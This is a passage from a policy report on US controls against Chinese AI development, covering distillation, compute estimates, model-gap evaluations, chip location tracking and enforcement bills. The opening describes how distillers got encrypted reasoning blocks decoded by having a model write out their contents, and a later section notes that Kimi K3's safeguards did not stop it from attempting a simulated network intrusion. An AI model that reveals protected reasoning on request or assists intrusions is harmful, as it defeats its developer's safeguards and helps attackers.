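Companies can show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. They may also send the full reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next question so that the model can continue its work. Distillers copied such blocks into new conversations and asked a model to write out their contents. They did not need to break the encryption because the company's own system could read the block. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their controls against this, and the security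 researchers said their attacks no longer worked.

Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers could collect by 90 to 99%, while blocking fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Those are early results from the company that built the safeguards, and it can't measure campaigns it hasn't noticed. A 99% cut in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 1.5 million, more than the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. But without the full reasoning, the student model would probably learn less from each exchange.

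### Sharing warnings

If one company improves its defenses, distillers can turn to another company's models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract cyber abilities from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. A warning helps the second company only if it arrives quickly and includes details the company can search for.

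Anthropic shares such details with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI shared its findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and through government channels. The White House has promised to pass on information and help companies coordinate. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that this plan would worry Chinese developers. The House committee wants Congress to fund a permanent center for sharing this information.

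### Subsidiaries that could buy access legally

Some Chinese companies could get American AI services through foreign subsidiaries, without false identities. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The headquarters test applies to advanced chips sold to such subsidiaries, but not to AI services. All three parents are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, but the list restricts only the Pentagon's own purchases.

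Each company sets its own policy. Google allows customers in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids them to distill its models. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce its terms. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere. Its policy is simpler to state, but a company it refuses can go through a reseller, and Anthropic then knows less about who is using its models. By contrast, OpenAI knew enough about some customers to suspend Alibaba-affiliated users in June over suspected distillation.

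### Legal proposals

Distillation is legal in the United States. Using stolen cards or account credentials is illegal, but the people responsible are often in China, where American courts can't easily reach them. The House committee wants officials to refer suitable cases for prosecution under economic espionage and computer fraud laws. It also wants Congress to define "adversarial distillation" as a controlled transfer of technology. The definition would cover anyone who gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training a competing model.

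This would avoid having to decide whether each answer contains controlled information, since the law would depend on how someone got the answers and what they did with them. But if it covered every breach of a company's terms, companies could change what export law forbids by rewriting their contracts. Just Security recommends a narrower approach, with strict rules for the most sensitive technical information and more flexibility elsewhere. That approach suits the danger of a model explaining how to build a weapon better than distillation, where most of the answers are harmless.

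The committee also asked BIS to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that such listings and sanctions were "on the table". A listing might not stop the companies from distilling American models. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, but Anthropic says the company was still collecting Claude's reasoning through 273 fraudulent accounts in June 2026.

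## How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Zhipu has been on the Entity List for almost two years, yet in June 2026 it released a model that did better on British hacking tests than any earlier open-weight model. Zhipu might have done even better with all the chips it wanted, so this result doesn't show that the controls have failed. Their effect is fairly visible in how many chips China has, but much harder to detect in the quality of Chinese models.

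### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese users have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

| Source of computing power | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
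| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A companion article estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese developers need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The ranges are wide, so the close agreement may be partly luck. One reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

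The figure for rented chips is the least certain. It is more than double what Grunewald's estimate implies, and it includes an allowance for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk also doubted that Chinese developers could train large models on chips so far away. But Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, so distance is evidently not a serious obstacle for every developer.

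Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the computing power from Chinese companies' chips. ChinaTalk counted about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, which have one main die each, and 650,000 of its 910C chips, which have two. Together they would need 1.9 million dies, and Huawei had obtained more than two million from TSMC through a front company. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, also made some of the dies, so these figures don't show exactly how many came from Taiwan. Still, much of the computing power in the "Chinese" row probably comes from dies that TSMC made because its customer checks failed, rather than from dies made in China.

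Those factories are also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips mounted beside an AI chip's processor to feed it data quickly. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that Huawei bought or smuggled most of this memory from abroad. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, can't buy the most advanced manufacturing tools. Without enough memory, a factory can't turn all its processor dies into AI chips.

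Grunewald expected this memory shortage to limit Chinese production in 2026. His median forecast was that China would acquire chips equal to 320,000 B300s that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The median is about 800,000 H100-equivalents if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, with legally imported H200s supplying 480,000 and Huawei 200,000. Hardly any H200s have arrived, which would leave about 320,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei and other sources. But he may have underestimated Huawei. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of the year, equal to about 190,000 H100s if they were all 910Bs and 440,000 if they were all 910Cs.

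The number of chips denied to China depends on how many it would have bought. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips there. Even if half the applications were duplicates, the remaining 1.7 million chips would add about 60% to ChinaTalk's total. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put China's AI market at $50 billion, which would also buy about 1.7 million chips at $30,000 each. However, he has an interest in making the market sound large. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of the chips the US government approved, so the American controls did not cause the whole shortfall.

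### Nvidia's disputed market share

The market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That was 44% fewer than a year earlier but still 34% of the market, ahead of Huawei's 28%. Huang had said in October 2025 that Nvidia was "100% out of China" and that its market share had fallen from 95% to zero, CBS News reported.

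Huang and IDC are probably not counting the same chips. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in China in the first half of 2025. For the whole year, IDC counted around 2.2 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. That leaves about a million for the second half, when Huang said Nvidia had left. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it included. Less powerful models, dealers' old stock and smuggled chips could all explain the difference, and Huang may have meant only Nvidia's own sales of data-center chips.

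Market share is also a poor guide to computing power. The 678,000 chips would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H20s, but 1.7 million if they were all B300s.

### How many months Chinese models are behind

Evaluators usually give a Chinese model a set of tests, look for an older American model with similar scores, and count the months between the two releases. The result depends heavily on the tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found DeepSeek's V4-Pro five months behind on 70 short hacking tasks. In a longer simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been among the best.

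The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on software, mathematics, science, abstract reasoning and hacking. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek presented V4-Pro as roughly level with the American models of the time.

| Evaluator | Model | Tests | Months behind |
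|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Open models, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | Zhipu GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | Zhipu GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models | General ability | 4 |

Evaluators disagree on whether the gap is growing. UK AISI found that it had narrowed since 2025, CAISI found that it was widening, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it fairly steady. UK AISI tested only hacking and used American models released up to February 2026 for comparison. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had ever measured, and it warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match them. CAISI included private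 tests, which developers can't prepare for in advance, but The Decoder suspects it of having a political agenda.

A newer Epoch AI estimate puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). That is longer than Epoch's May figure, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend. Chinese progress is also uneven. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

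All these comparisons depend on when companies release their models. An American developer that uses a model internally for three months before selling it has a larger lead than the gap between release dates. Comparing open models with closed ones is also not quite the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, although Chinese companies made the leading open models in these tests.

### What Kimi K3 could do

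*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed government test of a particular capability. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI first tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model tries to get as far as it can, from triggering a crash to making the browser run code of the attacker's choice.

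Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. It never reached the last and most dangerous stage, which the best models reached for about 20 of the 41 flaws. This was the clearest sign of a capability that Chinese developers still lacked, or at least had not released in a model.

The institutes also had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, while the two strongest American models completed it six and seven times. Because Kimi K3 had only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

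The network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off an alarm, and a deliberate route to the end, so success there doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the intrusion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can carry out a whole intrusion into a poorly defended network.

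The institutes disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer might have found those models less useful for hacking. They ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and the model's overall hacking score depends on ExploitBench alone. A different set of flaws might have produced a larger or smaller gap. Moonshot and its rivals have had more than four months since then to improve their models.

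### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", AI Frontiers reports. DeepSeek says it trained V3, released at the end of that year, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted their sale in October 2023. DeepSeek's early success therefore showed what good engineers could do with a modest number of legal American chips, and is not evidence that they could manage without them.

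DeepSeek later tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, with encouragement from Chinese officials. By mid-August 2025 it had failed and delayed the release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one, because a fault during training can interrupt thousands of chips that depend on one another.

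After the remote-access rule of November 2026, people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. They said chips available inside China could not make up for the loss. One of them estimated that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for chips to rent in Europe and reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

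A longer interval between models would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model was as close to the American frontier as the last. If Moonshot released a model once a year instead of every six months, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three, adding three months to the average lag. Moonshot's estimate assumes that it loses all access, but BIS may still license large rentals, and small ones remain legal.

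SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a Korean account of reporting by Reuters and The Information, quotes a researcher at a large Chinese technology company as saying "we're finished". Alibaba's chief executive told investors on 19 November that Chinese chips would support all of its training. He had a reason to reassure them, and the researcher spoke anonymously during a bad month. Delays to actual models will be better evidence than either statement.

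Chip shortages don't affect everyone in China. Media reports suggested in 2025 that up to 80% of the country's AI chips might be idle, many of them in badly managed data centers. If the reports are right, part of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents contributes very little to its best models. The idle chips may be too old, too scattered or too unreliable for Moonshot to use. AI Frontiers suggests that the controls may have encouraged state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons, but considers the evidence for this weak.

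### Why the gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls

Measuring how much the controls slowed Chinese AI would require knowing how it would have developed without them. That can't be observed, and no other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison. The United States also had advantages before October 2022 that could explain part of its lead. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese developers pay about an eighth of American salaries and that DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. These differences aren't entirely separate from the controls, because researchers prefer laboratories with enough chips to test their ideas.

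Comparing the gap between American and Chinese AI before and after the controls began in October 2022 doesn't show how much they slowed Chinese developers. Chinese companies could buy H800s for another year and H20s until April 2025, and both chips keep working long after a ban on new sales, so the controls' effect should have grown slowly. During the same years, Chinese developers reduced the gap by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models' answers. A small gap could mean that chip shortages matter little or that developers found ways around them.

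Better methods also reduce the need for chips. Zhipu says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, match models three or four times its size. If that is true, the gap in model quality will shrink even though the gap in computing power has not. But American companies can copy efficient designs from the models that Chinese developers publish.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. According to SBS, a source said DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. By that estimate, losing distillation could put DeepSeek another three to six months behind. This is one unnamed person's account of an internal guess, but DeepSeek knows better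 than outsiders what it trains on.

The delay to Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of chip controls from those of safeguards against distillation. Zhipu planned to release the model in November. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027 or later. American companies had strengthened their safeguards in September, just two months before the rule took effect.

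In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of American models' answers to slow updates to existing models first, because developers use those answers in post-training, which teaches an already capable model particular skills. Losing rented chips should do more harm to pretraining, the long first stage that a new flagship requires. But Qian cites a SemiAnalysis projection that post-training would use 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. If Chinese developers make the same shift, a shortage of chips will slow updates as well.

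Comparing Chinese companies with one another might be more informative. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips overseas, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If the rule has an effect, releases from Moonshot and Alibaba should slow more during 2027 than those from DeepSeek and Zhipu. Researchers would still have to account for how much each company depends on distillation, and four companies is a very small sample.

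### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

Huang argues that the controls are counterproductive because a ban on American chips pushes China to build its own industry, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market*, he says conceding the Chinese market "has already largely backfired".

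Chinese chipmakers have grown as Nvidia's position has weakened. Fortune (2025) reports that Cambricon's revenue rose about 44-fold in the first half of 2025. IDC found that Huawei's shipments grew from just over 300,000 in that half-year to 572,000 a year later, and that nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers it tracks shipped more. Chatham House gives an earlier example, Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone, which had 5G technology that the controls were supposed to prevent.

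Cambricon grew from a very small base, though. ChinaTalk estimates that all the chips Cambricon has sold are equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, less than 2% of China's total. The controls also may not have caused the growth, because demand for AI chips was rising almost everywhere. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 it made domestic chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan.

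Beijing has also limited American companies' chip sales. It requires Chinese companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Nvidia told regulators in August that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products. These limits weaken Huang's argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips, because Chinese companies can't become dependent if their government won't let them buy enough. The argument was stronger when they could buy as many H20s as they liked.

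Huang also says that keeping American competitors out of China strengthens Chinese chipmakers abroad. There was little sign of this by mid-2025, when AI Frontiers found only one announced Huawei project outside China, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government had retracted the announcement. Huawei could become a more serious exporter once it makes more chips than China needs.

The cost to Nvidia is easier to document. In one fiscal year, China provided $17 billion, or 13%, of its $130.5 billion in revenue, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. Nvidia later recorded a $4.5 billion charge because of the restrictions on the H20. If it could use the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers, it would lose less than its former Chinese revenue. Nvidia may have less to spend on research, but these accounts don't show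 how much less or whether the loss has slowed its chip development.

The strongest reply to Huang is that although banning Nvidia's chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, banning the machines that make chips limits how many Huawei can get. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, from selling them to SMIC. Without that pressure, SMIC would have received its first machine in 2019. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would then probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. That is a guess, but SBS reports that SMIC's lack of the best equipment was still holding back Chinese chip production in November 2026.

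If Huawei can already sell every chip its suppliers can make, allowing Nvidia to sell in China would add to China's computing power without immediately taking much from Huawei. In the longer term, Nvidia's sales could hurt Huawei, because scarcity lets it charge more, pay for new factories, and learn from customers who would once have ignored it. How much this matters depends on whether extra money can make up for the chipmaking machines China lacks.

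Americans have underestimated Chinese production before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC counted 812,000 shipped. The dies from TSMC may explain much of the difference, and if so, Huawei will need another source when they run out. Grunewald expects Chinese production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT makes more high-bandwidth memory.

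Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs, which DeepSeek failed to do with Huawei's chips in 2025.

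## Changes to how chips are tracked and sales are policed

Until Chinese factories can make many more chips, American chips will remain a large part of China's computing power, and smugglers will have buyers. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would make exporters keep track of chips after selling them, and Nvidia had just begun requiring some foreign customers to report where their chips are. Tracking would help with only some of the failures in the smuggling cases. For example, it can detect that an installed chip has moved, but not that a customer has resold one without unpacking it.

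### How timing a reply limits a chip's distance

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends locating chips by measuring communication delays. This is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, because whoever controls the building can feed a GPS receiver false signals. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key that its maker built in. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

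Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so each kilometer between the landmark and the chip adds 10 microseconds to the round trip. Suppose a landmark in Singapore contacts a chip that its owner says is in Johor, and the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds. The signal can have traveled at most 1,000 km in total, so the chip is no more than 500 km away. Radio signals in air travel about 50% faster, which would raise the limit to 750 km. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the mainland.

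A slow reply proves much less. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply might be in China, or near the landmark on a congested network. Landmarks also have to be close to the chips they check. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within about 1.4 milliseconds.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is about the price of 400 chips at $30,000 each. A rough version has already worked on Nvidia's H100. That shows the method is practical when the chip's owner cooperates, but not that it would withstand a smuggler with money and time.

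A smuggler could take control of a landmark, or extract a chip's secret key and load it into a decoy at the approved site. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tries to make decoys harder to use by identifying chips from tiny manufacturing differences. Its program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. In 480 runs on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

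However, the program takes about 2.9 seconds, much longer than the delays that landmarks measure. An owner who made it run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 km of fiber. For now, the fingerprint looks more useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for locating it. Tee and Happel also say it needs testing on many more chips, at different temperatures and after the chips have traveled.

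### Software, radio and features built into the chip

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring chips' performance. The tool collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, signs them with a certificate built into the chip, and sends them to Nvidia, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of reporting by The Register. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

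Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia has said that tens of millions are in use in approved countries. If the total is 20 million, Fleet Intelligence covers about 0.5% of them. The owner also installs the reporting software and can remove it. If Nvidia treats a failure to report as a breach of contract, removing the software would at least draw attention. That would matter to a cloud company that wants more chips, but not to a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

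Timing is also weak because the landmark has to accept the slowest reply an honest chip might send. A smuggler could run a chip in China and connect it by fiber to the approved site, so that its replies came from the right place but slightly late. Every extra millisecond the landmark allows would hide about 100 km of fiber. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that replies bypass the owner's computers and the internet.

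In the simulation, honest replies over ordinary 5G varied by 39 milliseconds, and the system caught every relayed reply only when the fiber was at least 2,000 km long. With a faster 5G setup, the variation fell to 2.6 milliseconds and the system caught every reply relayed over 300 km or more. But the simulation had a single chip on an otherwise idle network. A real data center would need its own 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier, and chip makers would have to add the radio to new chips.

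Designers could go further and put a protected processor beside the AI chip to check its location and enforce rules on its use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip makers began in 2027, most chips would have them between 2032 and 2035. A separate device attached to existing designs would be quicker to introduce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

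None of these methods does much about chips that smugglers have already moved. A software update can add tracking to recent chips if their owners install it, but someone running smuggled H100s in China has no reason to do so. Adding a device to an old chip requires finding the chip first. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and tracking would leave nearly all of that computing power there.

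### Whether tracking is a back door

American lawmakers introduced a chip-tracking bill in May 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, hidden features that let someone bypass normal security. According to Taipei Times (2025), Nvidia denied that its products had back doors and said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". The following week Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that officials were discussing changes to chips that would make them easier to locate.

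A chip can answer a timed message without a remote off switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the bill did not require off switches and prohibited features that would weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. Location checks can also disclose very little about where a chip is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a chip could time messages to a landmark itself and then report only that it was somewhere it was allowed to be.

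Buyers still have some reason to worry that later measures could let a government that controlled them shut down a data center in a friendly country as easily as one in China. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, first planned to combine tracking with a requirement that chips not start without a license, Reuters reported in 2025. He now intends to propose in 2027 that advanced chips verify a license before they connect. The 5G design would also stop a chip from working unless it kept passing location checks.

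In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) take the fear of hidden weaknesses seriously. They cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and suggest open designs that experts from several countries can examine. Such a review could reassure buyers about what a current chip does, but not about what Congress might require in later chips.

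American chip companies have mainly objected that tracking might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. The association's point that nobody has tested it worldwide is still fair, but starting the requirement with a few high-risk countries could provide that test.

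### Inspections that are harder to stage

Tracking can't detect boxed chips, so they have to be inspected in person. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and they draw practical lessons from the Supermicro indictment, in which prosecutors allege that people in the scheme put serial-number stickers on dummy servers and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm. An inspector should therefore check the identities of those present against a list sent in advance, look for tampered labels, and switch on a random sample of machines to read the chips' built-in signatures.

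Video inspections are cheaper, but the customer can stage what the camera shows or use AI to fake it. Inspectors could also pick chips at random and tell the customer to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centers already replace faulty chips regularly, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s. Removing one processor from a newer, densely packed rack might be more disruptive.

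A small sample would have been enough to expose a shortage as large as Megaspeed's. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 processors, and Nvidia found about 86,000. If Megaspeed couldn't have retrieved the other 50,000, and officials had asked for ten chips chosen at random, the chance of it producing all ten would have been (86/136)¹⁰, or about 1%. Failing to produce a chip wouldn't prove that it was in China, but it would justify a full inspection. For this method, BIS would need to keep a register of serial numbers and owners, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

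Independent auditors could do much of this work. If a supplier's own employees find a problem, the supplier may lose a valuable customer, as Nvidia did when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit outside auditors, which it does not do now. If the exporter chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to keep the exporter happy, so it would be better for BIS to assign auditors.

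Auditors who visit only declared sites will miss undeclared ones. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors visited known facilities in Iraq but failed to discover a secret weapons program. An inspector in Malaysia wouldn't have found the server rack in Shanghai, but might have found that the Malaysian buyer no longer had it. Inspections inside China are harder because visits need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted, according to a letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Licensed sales to China therefore lack a check that could work fairly well in Malaysia.

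### BIS's resources and the penalties for violations

BIS has few people for this work. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in recent years it has made somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year for all kinds of controlled products. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole agency for the 2027 fiscal year. That is less than the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors explicitly allege went to China in the Supermicro indictment. Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this budget would be too small, and describe BIS's technology as outdated.

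More money would help BIS inspect more sites and follow up more warnings, but it would not make senior officials act on what investigators find. It would not have prevented every delay in the Megaspeed case, since by Bessent's account Commerce held off listing the company for months.

In its April 2026 report, the committee recommends higher penalties because it thinks exporters treat fines as a cost of doing business. The Export Control Reform Act caps a civil fine at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. In a hypothetical case, a company makes $60 million in profit on a $100 million illegal sale and has a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum fine of $200 million. Its expected fine is $50 million, so the sale is still profitable on average. Doubling either the maximum fine or the chance of getting caught would raise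 the expected fine to $100 million.

The example leaves out prison and the loss of export privileges, which may frighten executives more than a fine. Large penalties below the legal limit also hurt companies. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over exports to a Chinese military university. But higher fines do little to deter a foreign shell company that has no assets for the government to take. The committee cites a growing list of violations as evidence that deterrence is failing, but the list could also be growing because investigators are looking harder.

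### Rewards for informants and liability for executives

Warehouse workers, brokers and salespeople often know about smuggling long before BIS does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give informants 10 to 30% of the fines their information helps the government collect. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and that employers could not dismiss or harass the employee who made it. The bill still needed the House's approval.

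The reward on a fine the size of Cadence's would be $14 million to $42 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants on the same scale since 2012, so the approach has been tried, though not against chip smuggling. Rewards depend on the fines BIS collects, so an employee of a large American exporter would have more reason to come forward than a driver for a Malaysian shell company. The deadlines would add to BIS's workload, and some reports will come from rivals or angry former employees.

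Exporters are already liable if they ignore obvious warning signs, and Avellar and Grunewald note that exporters are not allowed to deliberately avoid learning inconvenient facts. But it is difficult to prove what a company chose not to ask. The committee therefore wants BIS to require chief executives to personally sign applications for high-risk licenses, certifying that the application is accurate and that the company has reasonable checks against diversion. A knowingly or recklessly false certificate could lead to prosecution.

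A signature would have settled who was responsible at Nvidia, where the chief executive and the general counsel gave lawmakers different answers. The requirement would apply only to sales that need a license, so it would not have covered the chips in Operation Gatekeeper, which the buyers claimed would stay in permitted places. The November 2026 rule makes it more useful, because many more sales to Southeast Asia now need licenses. Executives may protect themselves by collecting paperwork from subordinates without examining customers any more closely.

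The committee also wants BIS to close exceptions in its rule for foundries. A Chinese designer that BIS has not approved can still order advanced chips if the chips have fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if they omit high-bandwidth memory and stay below other limits. The committee argues that designers can stay just under these limits and still get powerful AI chips. The proposal targets the kind of failure that let Huawei obtain millions of dies from TSMC, and a foundry can check a transistor count itself. Honest designers of ordinary chips would have to wait for approval, so the committee also wants faster vetting.

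### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include both the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act in the annual defense bill, according to people familiar with the talks (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The final text was not yet public, and neither measure was law. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades, so both measures had a good chance of becoming law. But in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a different chip provision removed from that year's bill.

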